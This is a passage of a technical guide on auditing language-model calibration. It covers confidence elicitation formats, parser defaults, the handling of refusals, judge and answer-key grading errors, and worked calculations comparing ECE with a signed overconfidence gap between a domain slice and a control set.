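An auditor with law as the slice and arithmetic as the control would find a smaller calibration error on law than on arithmetic with the first prompt, and a much larger one with the second. This is because reasoning helped the model solve arithmetic problems, while its confidence stayed high with both prompts. Neither result is the true comparison, since each prompt reflects a different way of using the model. The auditor should use the same reasoning setting as the model's users and record it.

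### Numbers, named classes and phrases

Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 carry the same information, though the first matches the arithmetic of calibration and the second uses whole numbers, which most readers find familiar. When Kim and Kang repeated their main experiment with the 0-to-100 scale, the result hardly changed. The format of the request mattered more for Llama-3-8B, which often left out the required label, so only 25.9% of its replies were usable. For each of the other four models, at least 99.1% were usable.

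With named classes, the model chooses from a fixed list of words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a probability range of 0.1. The ranges give every label a numerical meaning, but differences within a range are lost. In the paper's four models, class-based confidence discriminated less well than token confidence, but it still helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

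If the labels have no stated ranges, the auditor has to assign numbers to them, and those numbers can determine the audit's result. Suppose a model's stated confidence is "high" for every answer in the slice, where it is 70% accurate, and "very high" for every answer in the control set, where it is 90% accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven labels evenly from 0 to 1, which makes "high" 83% and "very high" 100%. The overconfidence gaps are then 13 and 10 points, a difference of 3. Another auditor might reasonably set the labels at 90% and 95%. The gaps would then be 20 and 5 points, and the difference of 15 would exceed the 10-point threshold in the drug-interaction plan.

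This is harder still when the model chooses its own phrases, because their meaning can vary by subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked seven models to include in each answer one phrase expressing their confidence. The seven question sets included medicine, case law and mathematics. The researchers then calculated how often the answers containing each phrase were right. For example, on yes-or-no questions requiring several facts, GPT-4o was right 20 of the 31 times it wrote "fairly certain", or 65%.

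That share varied substantially between sets. For a typical phrase, the standard deviation across sets was about 23% of the mean. The order of the phrases also varied, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 between two sets, where 1 would mean the same order. A phrase could therefore accompany a model's safer answers in one subject and its riskier answers in another.

The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase tended to follow the model's overall accuracy on the set, with an average correlation of 0.76. A simple explanation is that a model's choice of phrase depends little on how accurate it is in the subject. If a model writes "fairly sure" about equally often in geography and pharmacology but is more accurate in geography, a larger share of its "fairly sure" answers will be right in geography.

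The phrases models use to express confidence may follow something other than accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared them with how consistently a model repeated a claim when it answered again. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They used each phrase's average consistency on one set to predict its consistency on new questions from that set and on other sets. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on the new questions and 0.26 on the other sets, and every other model also did worse on other sets. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases came from answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

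Numbers, or named classes with printed ranges, are safer than phrases like "fairly sure" for comparing a slice with a control set. The accuracy of answers stated at 80% can also vary by subject, but the auditor can check each set's accuracy against 80%, and the audit is meant to measure that gap. Because "fairly sure" has no defined accuracy, when its accuracy differs between slice and control, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is more overconfident in one set or uses the phrase differently.

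### One guess or several, one sample or several

Asking a model for several guesses, each with a probability, makes it consider alternatives. This can counter a problem that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues observed when they asked for confidence in each of four options separately. Only one option could be right, but when the answer was in the model's reply, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. When the model lists its guesses together, the auditor can instruct it to keep the total probability at or below 100%, then use the first guess's probability as the model's confidence.

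Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.178 when it gave several guesses and 0.250 when it reasoned first and then gave one guess. On arithmetic, the single guess after reasoning was better, with an ECE of 0.101 against 0.196. Asking for several guesses suits questions with a few plausible short answers, but it makes the reply longer and less like one in ordinary use.

The auditor can also ask the same question several times and combine the replies, but what the result means depends on how they are combined. Suppose three replies give answer A at 90%, A at 80% and B at 70%. The share of replies that give A is 67%, which measures how consistently the model chooses A. The average confidence of those replies is 85%, which measures how confident the model says it is when it chooses A.

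| Rule | Confidence in A |
|---|---|
| Share of replies that give A | 2/3 = 67% |
| Confidence given to A, divided by all confidence given | 170/240 = 71% |
| Mean confidence in the replies that give A | 170/2 = 85% |

The first rule does not use the stated numbers. The third uses them but does not account for disagreement between replies, so it reduces random variation in the numbers without correcting a general tendency to overstate them. Xiong and colleagues tested the first two rules, along with one for replies that rank several guesses. This ranking rule assigns probabilities so that, for any two answers A and B, A's probability divided by the sum of both matches as closely as possible how often A ranks above B. With five replies per question from GPT-4, the ranking rule had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for the share of replies that agree.

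In 2023, agreement between samples was a much better measure of confidence than the model's stated confidence, raising GPT-3.5's AUROC on arithmetic from 0.55 to 0.93. In the 2026 comparison on trivia, agreement did worse than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models, questions and number of samples all differed, but part of the contrast is probably due to errors of memory, since a model usually repeats a false belief but may not repeat a slip in arithmetic. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

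An audit of what users read should take one reply per question at the normal sampling settings. Repeated sampling measures how much the stated number varies by chance. The auditor can then average the numbers for a fixed answer, but should treat agreement between answers as a separate signal.

### What changes when the answer stays the same

Kim and Kang separated the effect of measurement from the effect of the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets: trivia, school science, common misconceptions and four MMLU subjects. This gave 20 combinations, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. Using a prompt from Tian and colleagues, they had the models give a short answer and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidence and grades fixed while varying how they measured token confidence.

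The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. Kim and Kang therefore measured token confidence for the same answers after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced them. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. A third version, which only moved the word "Answer:" into the model's reply, made little difference. On average, token confidence had a lower AUROC than stated confidence after the bare question (0.568 against 0.702) and a higher one after the full prompt (0.757 against 0.702).

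Across the 20 combinations, stated and token confidence differed in ECE by 0.304 on average when the answer followed the bare question. Changing the preceding text shifted this difference by 0.287. In 8 combinations, the signal with the lower ECE switched, with 95% intervals that excluded zero both before and after. There were also 8 such reversals under AUROC. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

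Most of the shift came from the instructions, especially the instruction to give only a short answer. The request for a probability had much less effect on the ranking of answers. A stricter grading rule, which required an exact match with a reference answer, also moved the ECE difference by 0.181 when token confidence came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the full prompt. With lettered options instead of free text, the ECE shift was at most 0.057 in four of the five models, but it remained large in Qwen3.5-9B. An auditor would probably have less trouble adding token confidence to a four-option test than to a free-text one, but should still check for a shift.

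A second experiment concerned stated confidence itself. Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model supply only the probability. When they supplied the model's own answer again, its mean confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any combination, so the procedure itself had little effect. They then tried other answers to the same questions:

| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
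|---|---|
| Reference answer minus another accepted form of it (trivia) | +11.4 points |
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +5.6 points |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +4.4 points |

Stated confidence barely separated the right answer from a plausible wrong one. The right answer received less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether it was correct. On trivia, when the researchers supplied a less common form of the right answer, it received 1.9 points less confidence than the wrong answer. This could matter in a drug slice if the options use unfamiliar brand names while the control uses everyday words.

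These pairs came from difficult questions, ones that another model had answered wrongly, and the models' own accuracy on them was only 23.6%. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for preferring the right one, so the 5.6 points probably understate how well the models separate right from wrong on questions in general. When the researchers supplied an answer taken from a different question, mean confidence was only 18.3%, which shows that the models responded to the content.

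The third comparison in the table relates to the ownership effect. The model still favoured its own mistake without being told who had written the supplied answer. Confidence may therefore rise when the supplied answer matches what the model would have answered, in addition to the effect of the answer's position in the conversation.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated and token confidence. Much of it also applies to an audit that uses stated confidence alone:

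| Choice | What to report | Needed for stated confidence alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the answer | Full prompt and sampling settings | Yes |
| Answer under assessment | That confidence and grade refer to the model's own answer | Yes |
| Text before the answer when reading token confidence | Full text and where the answer starts | No |
| Token probabilities | Rule for combining them | No |
| Grading | Rule for correctness and answer format | Yes |
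| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | Yes |
| ECE calculation | Estimator and bins | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for differences | Yes |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording | In a second call |

Published work often omits some of these details. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods in 12 earlier comparisons, and the papers did not fully report the text before the answer for four of the methods. Their own experiments covered short English answers given without prior reasoning and did not include closed models.

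### One request for both sets, in several wordings

The auditor must use the same prompt, scale, sampling settings and model version for the slice and the control. This includes any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the reasoning setting and the position of the answer in a second call. Some services do not let the auditor control every setting. For instance, the Claude Sonnet 5 interface in the 2026 trivia study did not accept a temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens. In such cases, the auditor should record that the provider's default applied. Mixing the slice and control questions in random order prevents an unannounced model update from affecting mainly one set.

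Using the same request for both sets removes one source of bias, but the wording may still suit one set better than the other, as reasoning did with arithmetic and law. In the trivia study, the researchers kept the answers the same and asked for confidence again, once with a paraphrased request and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Individual scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a change in wording shifts the scores in only one set, that shift becomes part of the measured difference between the sets.

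The auditor should run at least three wordings, including one that asks for the chance of being wrong, and calculate the difference in overconfidence between slice and control for each. If overconfidence were 12, 10 and 13 points higher on the drug-interaction slice than on the near control, the excess would not be specific to one wording. Differences of 12, 2 and −4 points would mean that the first result depended on its prompt. The registered plan should name the main wording and list the others. With four lists of 400 questions, collecting the answers takes 1,600 calls, and each wording of the confidence question adds another 1,600.

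## Parsing, refusals and grading

Every measure in the audit comes from a table with one row per question. A program called a parser reads the answer and the confidence from each reply, and a grading rule decides whether the answer is right. Three rows might look like this:

| Set | Reply | Answer | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | Answer: C. Confidence: 85 | C | 85% | Yes |
| Slice | I can't advise on combining medicines. | ? | ? | ? |
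| Control | The answer is B, I'm fairly sure. | B | ? | Yes |

The auditor needs a rule for handling the question marks. If they are more common in the slice than in the control, the rule alone can create a difference between the two gaps.

### When the parser supplies the number

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions each and requested a confidence from 0 to 100. The parser looked first for a number after the label "Confidence:", then for any whole number from 0 to 100. If it found neither, it recorded 50.

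For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the parser recorded a confidence of 50 for 980 of the 1,500 replies. The first version of the paper treated these values as confidence the model had stated, and reported an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance. It claimed that the model had a distinct kind of failure, and inferred that training mattered more than size, because the much smaller GPT-oss-20B had done better. The second version withdraws both claims. On the 518 replies with a stated confidence and a readable answer, AUROC is 0.800.

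The filled-in values carried no information about correctness. Accuracy was 90.0% where the parser had supplied the number and 89.6% where the model had. Cacioli could identify the filled-in values because GPT-oss-120B never stated 50 itself. If a model sometimes did, the finished table would not show which 50s came from the parser.

A default like this also distorts the overconfidence gap. When accuracy is 90%, an answer recorded at 50% confidence contributes −40 points. The share of missing values ranged from 59% on natural science to 74% on factual recall. If a model had 90% accuracy and no real gap in either domain, the default would produce gaps of about −24 and −30 points, a false difference of 6 points.

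Other defaults err in the opposite direction. The grading prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, instructs the grader to record a confidence of 100 when a reply gives none. Auditors should record missing values as missing, then handle them by a stated rule.

The parser can also pick up the wrong number. DeepSeek-R1's output includes its reasoning, and Cacioli's parser took the first confidence it found. This differed from the final confidence on 82 questions, where the first averaged 82.0 and the last 87.4. AUROC barely changed (0.769 instead of 0.766), but reading only the final answer avoids the problem. A parser that takes the first standalone letter as the answer can also mistake the article "A" for option A.

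### Refusals and unreadable replies

The simplest treatment is to drop any reply that lacks a usable answer or confidence. The gap then describes only the questions with usable replies, and these may be easier than the rest.

Michael and colleagues followed the stricter rule of dropping a question for every model if any model failed to answer it. Their cleaning removed most of the logic puzzles but only 0.5% of the science questions, so a slice and its control can shrink very unevenly. The rule also makes one model's result depend on which other models are in the study.

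ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, keep every question. They tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and scored each refusal or unreadable reply as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence. They argue that dropping these replies would flatter models that refuse most often on difficult questions. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%, while Anthropic's models had almost none.

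This rule is sensible for ranking models, because a model cannot improve its score by refusing questions it would get confidently wrong. It is less suitable for comparing a slice with a control. Most refusals were to questions asking for an exact word from a well-known text, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model that declines to quote a novel may still know the word, so 25% is a poor measure of its confidence. The rule also gives refusals an expected gap of zero, which pulls an overconfident set's gap towards zero in proportion to its refusals.

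Suppose the drug-interaction slice and its near control have 400 questions each. The model refuses 80 questions in the slice (20%) and 8 in the control (2%). It states 85% confidence in every answer, and gets 224 of 320 right in the slice (70%) and 294 of 392 in the control (75%). To illustrate the stricter rule, suppose a second model refuses the same questions and 40 more in the slice. The first model got only 16 of those 40 right.

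| Rule | Slice gap | Control gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 points |
| Drop questions that either model refused | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.7 points |
| Score refusals as 25% with a random option | 12.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 points |
| Score refusals as wrong at 100% | 32.0 | 11.8 | 20.2 points |

The third row uses the expected result of a random choice. The last row shows how a refusal that contains neither an answer nor a confidence would be scored under the grading prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Only that row would put the difference above the audit's 10-point threshold, although the first model's replies are the same in every row.

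Dropping refusals is the best main rule for a slice comparison, because the gap is meant to describe the confidence a model states. The auditor should report the refusal rate separately alongside the gap, and the 25% rule is a useful check. In a before-and-after audit, the auditor should also compute the gap on questions that both versions answered. Otherwise, fine-tuning that makes a model attempt questions it used to refuse could raise the gap without changing its confidence on any question it already answered.

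It helps to record why a reply is unusable. If the reply was cut off or lacks a label, the auditor can send the question again, with the same limit on retries in both sets. But "I don't know" expresses low confidence, so dropping it makes the model look more confident than it was.

Automatic graders can confuse these categories. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), smaller models that graded their own replies sometimes failed to mark a reply as "not attempted". The study therefore used GPT-4o-mini to grade every model.

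### How grading errors raise the gap

Let c be mean confidence in a set, a the true accuracy and e the fraction of right answers that the grader marks wrong. Measured accuracy is then a(1 − e), so

measured gap = c − a(1 − e) = (c − a) + e × a.

If the grader rejects a fraction e of a model's right answers, the gap (stated confidence minus measured accuracy) rises by e times the true accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on both sets, and the grader rejects 10% of its right answers in the slice but only 1% in the control. The slice's gap rises by 8 points and the control's by 0.8, which creates a false difference of 7.2 points. The same error rate raises the gap more when the model is more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject.

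Graders can also accept wrong answers. Accepting a fraction f of them lowers the gap by f × (1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. In a before-and-after audit, a constant error rate cancels only if accuracy stays the same. For example, if f is zero and accuracy on the slice rises by 20 points, wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers adds 2 points to the change in the gap.

With four lettered options, the grader only has to compare letters, but free-text answers need a matching rule. Exact match rejects "haemorrhage" when the key is "bleeding", and it will reject more right answers in a field with many synonyms, brand names or units. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the key would mark "kidney stones, not bleeding" correct. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a language model to grade answers, with instructions to accept equivalent formats and small numerical differences. The benchmark's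 reviewer instructions warn that exact match had sometimes marked right answers wrong.

### Model judges in specialist fields

A language model used as a grader is often called a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that judges had trouble grading mathematics and reasoning questions that they could not answer themselves. Asking the judge to solve the problem first was not enough, because the judge often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The study's remedy was to have the judge solve the problem separately, then show it that solution as a reference.

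An auditor usually has an answer key to serve as the reference, but the judge must still decide whether a differently worded answer matches it. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts:

| | Human: right | Human: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The human raters and the judge agreed on 88.3% of answers, and in most of the disagreements the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted. The judge rejected 15% of the answers the raters marked correct, including some that were consistent with the key but less specific. Accuracy was 72.0% according to the raters and 62.1% according to the judge, so using the judge's grades would add 9.9 points to an overconfidence gap.

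Judges can do much better on general factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge's grades matched a human annotator's on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single right answer, so its errors could move the gap by at most 2 points. If an auditor's judge performed like the first judge on a legal slice and like this one on a general control, grading alone would make the slice look at least about 8 points worse.

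Judges also make mistakes on medical questions. *ECG-LLM* (2025) tested models on questions about electrocardiography and had an expert check a sample of the judge's verdicts. The expert agreed with the judge on every answer it had marked right, but found that nearly half of those it had marked wrong were also right. At that rate, a judged accuracy of 60% would mean a true accuracy of almost 80%. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge's agreement with medical experts was 0.649 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements came from poor Polish or incorrect terminology rather than the medical content.

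Specialists also disagree with each other, which is part of the problem. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.47 to 0.71 between LLM judges and physicians on complex reasoning tasks, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. A better judge cannot settle questions whose answers physicians dispute. An auditor can leave these questions out of both the domain slice and the control set if reviewers identify them before seeing the model's answers.

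### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key turns a right answer into an apparent error, often one made with high confidence. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They confirmed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 63 to 28. On all text-only questions, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36.

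Corrected keys account for only part of this improvement. Some questions had also been ambiguous or incomplete, and after the repair, models became 2 to 11 points more confident on those with faulty wording. The benchmark is also unusual because it accepted only questions that leading models had failed. A question with a wrong key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

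Errors in answer keys can vary by subject. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports expert reviews of samples of its questions, with an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If every disagreement meant a wrong key and a model's true accuracy were 50% in both groups, wrong keys would make the gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy only 1.3 points larger for the health questions than for the full set. Compared with a control whose keys were all correct, they would make it 9 points larger. The auditor should therefore check the keys in both sets equally thoroughly.

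### Questions with several right answers

"Name a drug that interacts with warfarin" has many right answers. If the key lists only some of them, the grader will reject the others. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show that the number of right answers affects the gap even when the key is complete. They wrote 12,000 questions from fixed templates, such as one that asks for a person who won a given award between two years, where changing the range of years changed the number of right answers. Ten experts checked the underlying facts.

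| Llama-3.1-70B | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Overconfidence gap | 46.8 points | 30.6 points |

Allowing more right answers made the questions easier, but the model's confidence fell slightly. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore differed by 16 points, even though the questions covered the same subjects and used the same templates. A slice and its control should match in how many right answers their questions allow, and the simplest way to ensure this is to allow only one.

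### Checking both sets

For each set, the auditor should report how many replies the parser read by its main rule, how many needed a fallback, and how many were refusals, "I don't know" answers or unreadable text. Cacioli recommends publishing such counts for each model. A slice comparison also needs them for each set, because a low overall rate of any of these problems can hide a high rate in the slice. Keeping the raw replies lets others rerun the parser.

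A human grader, such as a pharmacist for the drug lists, should also grade a sample from both sets, mixed in random order, without seeing the automatic verdict, the model's confidence or the model's version. The sample should include enough answers from each verdict, because any right answers the automatic grader rejected will be among those it marked wrong. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a blinded rater scored 100 texts selected to cover different models and judge scores. On a scale of 0 to 4, the rater's scores were on average 0.65 points higher than the judge's.

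Suppose the judge marks 60% of the slice's answers right. The pharmacist checks 50 of these and finds one wrong, then checks 50 of those marked wrong and finds ten right. Estimated true accuracy is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 66.8%, so the slice's gap is 6.8 points smaller than it first appeared. With samples of this size, the correction has a margin of error of about 5 points, which the final interval must account for.

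*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a corrected estimate of accuracy with confidence intervals. But a correction based on the judge's error rates on one set may not suit the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models, since a judge's error rates may differ between them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that allows the rates to vary across parts of the data. The auditor should estimate them separately for the slice and the control. Reviewing only the slice's apparent errors would be a mistake, because restoring right answers that had been marked wrong would lower the slice's gap, while similar grading errors in the control would remain.

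## Computing calibration error and the overconfidence gap

After grading, each usable answer i has a stated confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a grade yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a set of N answers, the overconfidence gap is

G = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

which is the same as mean confidence minus accuracy. For ECE, the auditor first sorts the answers into bins. If bin b holds n_b answers with mean confidence conf(b) and accuracy acc(b), then

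ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |conf(b) − acc(b)|

Either measure can go into a difference-in-differences, with ECE simply taking the place of G.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 questions from the domain slice and 400 from the control set, both before and after fine-tuning, and the model always states its confidence as 60%, 80% or 95%. The three middle columns show how many answers at each confidence level were correct.

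| Set | At 0.60 | At 0.80 | At 0.95 | Mean confidence | Accuracy | G | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice before | 24 of 40 | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| Slice after | 12 of 20 | 42 of 60 | 90 of 120 | 0.87 | 0.72 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Control before | 52 of 80 | 128 of 160 | 144 of 160 | 0.82 | 0.81 | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| Control after | 48 of 80 | 128 of 160 | 144 of 160 | 0.82 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.02 |

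In the first row, accuracy at the three levels is 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85, so confidence is too high by 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The levels hold 20%, 40% and 40% of the answers, so ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06.

The difference-in-differences is (0.15 − 0.06) − (0.02 − 0.01) = +0.08 for the gap and (0.15 − 0.06) − (0.02 − 0.03) = +0.10 for ECE. Both measures rise by 0.09 on the slice, but on the control the gap rises while ECE falls. Before fine-tuning, 65% of the control answers given with 60% confidence were right, so the model was slightly underconfident at that level. After fine-tuning, four fewer were right, which brought accuracy down to exactly 60%. This improves ECE, because stated confidence now matches accuracy at that level, but it also moves the gap slightly towards overconfidence, because accuracy fell and confidence didn't.

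Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different estimates for the slice. Subtracting an "improvement" on the control makes the slice-specific rise in ECE a quarter larger than the slice-specific rise in the gap, though nothing more happened on the slice. (Four answers out of 400 could easily be chance, which is a matter for the intervals in the next section.)

### Why the gap never exceeds ECE

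The gap can also be computed bin by bin:

G = Σ (n_b/N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))

These are the terms of ECE with their signs kept. Terms of opposite sign offset each other when added, so the absolute value of G is never larger than ECE. The two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions, as on the slice, where confidence is too high or exactly right at every level, and on the control set after fine-tuning. On the control set before fine-tuning, the absolute value of G is smaller than ECE because the 60% answers were underconfident and the 95% answers were overconfident.

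Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, prove more generally that calibration error never rises when we merge two groups of predictions and give the merged group their average score. Merging until one group is left reduces the error to |G|.

Together, the two measures show how much error lies on each side. Let O be the part of ECE from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones. Then ECE = O + U and G = O − U, so

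O = (ECE + G)/2 and U = (ECE − G)/2

On the control set, O stays at 0.02 while U falls from 0.01 to 0, so the whole change is a drop in underconfidence.

The overconfidence gap and ECE can be nearly equal or very different. On the life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues wrote, Claude Haiku 3 had a gap of about 27 points and an ECE of 0.267, so it was overconfident at almost every confidence level. GPT-o3 had a mean confidence of 54.1% and an accuracy of 54.2%, a gap of −0.1 points, but its ECE was 0.029.

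A small model in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* is a more extreme case. After training, it gave 494 trivia answers a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. The first group was right 22.3% of the time and the second 77.1%. These figures give a gap of about 0.4 points and an ECE of about 0.18. An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model was almost perfectly calibrated, even though its stated confidence was off by 17 or 18 points on nearly every answer.

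ECE alone can be just as misleading. If fine-tuning moved a model from 5 points underconfident to 5 points overconfident at every confidence level, ECE would stay at 0.05 while the gap rose by 10 points. For this reason, Michael and colleagues report a signed measure from psychology alongside ECE. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) introduced Net Calibration Error in *Overconfidence is Key* to capture the direction of miscalibration in stated confidence. They found that the language and vision-language models they tested were overconfident most of the time.

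### Splitting the change into confidence and accuracy

Because the gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, any change in it has two parts:

change in G = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

On the slice, mean confidence rose from 0.82 to 0.87 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.72, so the gap grew by 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. On the control, confidence did not change and accuracy fell by 0.01. Subtracting the control's change leaves a difference-in-differences of 0.08, of which 0.05 comes from higher confidence and 0.03 from lower accuracy.

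The auditor should report both parts because they can have different causes, which a later section discusses. The model's stated confidence may have risen while its accuracy stayed the same, or its accuracy on pharmacology questions may have fallen while its confidence stayed the same. The split is exact and requires no bins. ECE has no equally simple split because it averages the absolute values of the bins' gaps, and some bins may be overconfident while others are underconfident.

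The accuracy part should be computed from the whole slice rather than from individual confidence levels, because fine-tuning can change which questions fall at each level. Among slice answers at 95%, accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, while accuracy on the whole slice fell by only 4 points. After fine-tuning, the model stated 95% for 120 answers, up from 80 before, and some of the additional ones were probably answers it used to mark 80% or 60%. When less accurate answers move up to a level, accuracy at that level can fall even if the model gets the same questions right as before.

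### Choosing the bins

In the example, each of the three stated values can be its own bin. When a model uses many values, the auditor has to choose the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins (also called equal-mass or adaptive bins) each contain the same number of answers, so they are narrow where answers are common and wide where answers are rare.

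*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) describes two weaknesses of equal-width bins. Confident models put most of their predictions near the top of the scale, so one or two bins determine most of ECE. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can also fall into the same bin and cancel out. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 in tests on image classifiers, the ranking of recalibration methods was much more stable with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins.

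Cancellation depends on how coarse the bins are. If the auditor put all the control answers in the worked example into one bin, ECE would equal the gap, so it would rise from 0.01 to 0.02 rather than fall from 0.03 to 0.02. The difference-in-differences in ECE would then be 0.08 instead of 0.10.

Wide bins hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain few answers, which makes their measured accuracy noisy. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that ECE can't be used to choose the number of bins, because it usually decreases with fewer bins and can reach zero with just one. Most researchers use 10 or 15 bins by convention.

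ECESweep is one proposed rule for choosing the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. The rule increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and uses the largest number that meets this condition. This suits a single set of answers, but in a slice comparison it could give six bins for the slice and eleven for the control, and part of the difference in ECE would then come from the different bin counts.

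How much the choice matters varies a great deal:

- *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration in English and other languages with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. English was substantially better calibrated every time. From 10 bins upwards, the error for the other languages stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% in one model and between 26.8% and 28.3% in the other.
- Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU. ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 equal-count bins it was 0.051.
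- *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared recalibrated stated confidence with a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations. On the same 842 questions, their ECEs were almost tied with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034) and clearly apart with 15 (0.037 and 0.050).

Arithmetic guarantees part of the increase that Dai and Wang found, because going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins cuts every bin in two, and by the merging result above, that can never lower ECE. ECEs computed with 10 and 20 bins are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions. The difference between 0.05 and 0.10 is as large as many of the effects auditors might be looking for.

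For a slice comparison, the most important rule is to use the same bin edges for all four sets. Equal-count bins make this harder because their edges depend on the stated confidences in each set. In the worked example, the median confidence on the slice rises from 80% before fine-tuning to 95% afterwards, so the edge between two equal-count bins would move. An auditor who wants equal-count bins can compute the edges once from all the answers pooled and apply them to each set.

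Answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% should have their own bin. Michael and colleagues use ten equal-width bins for confidence below 100% and an eleventh for 100%. Suppose a model states 92% for 50 answers and gets all of them right, and states 100% for another 50 and gets 46 right. If all 100 answers share a bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so the calibration error is zero. Separate bins show that the first group is underconfident by 8 points and the second, which matters more to an auditor, is overconfident by 8.

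The auditor also has to decide which bin a value on the edge belongs to. Models tend to state round numbers, and the edges of equal-width bins are round numbers too, so a large share of answers can fall exactly on an edge. An answer of 80% is grouped with 75% if the software includes the upper edge in each bin, and with 85% if it includes the lower edge. The ECE formula in the paper by Michael and colleagues includes the upper edge, while the bins listed for its calibration plots include the lower edge. The choice can move hundreds of answers at 80% into a different bin, though it doesn't affect a score like 0.8134.

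### When a model states only a few numbers

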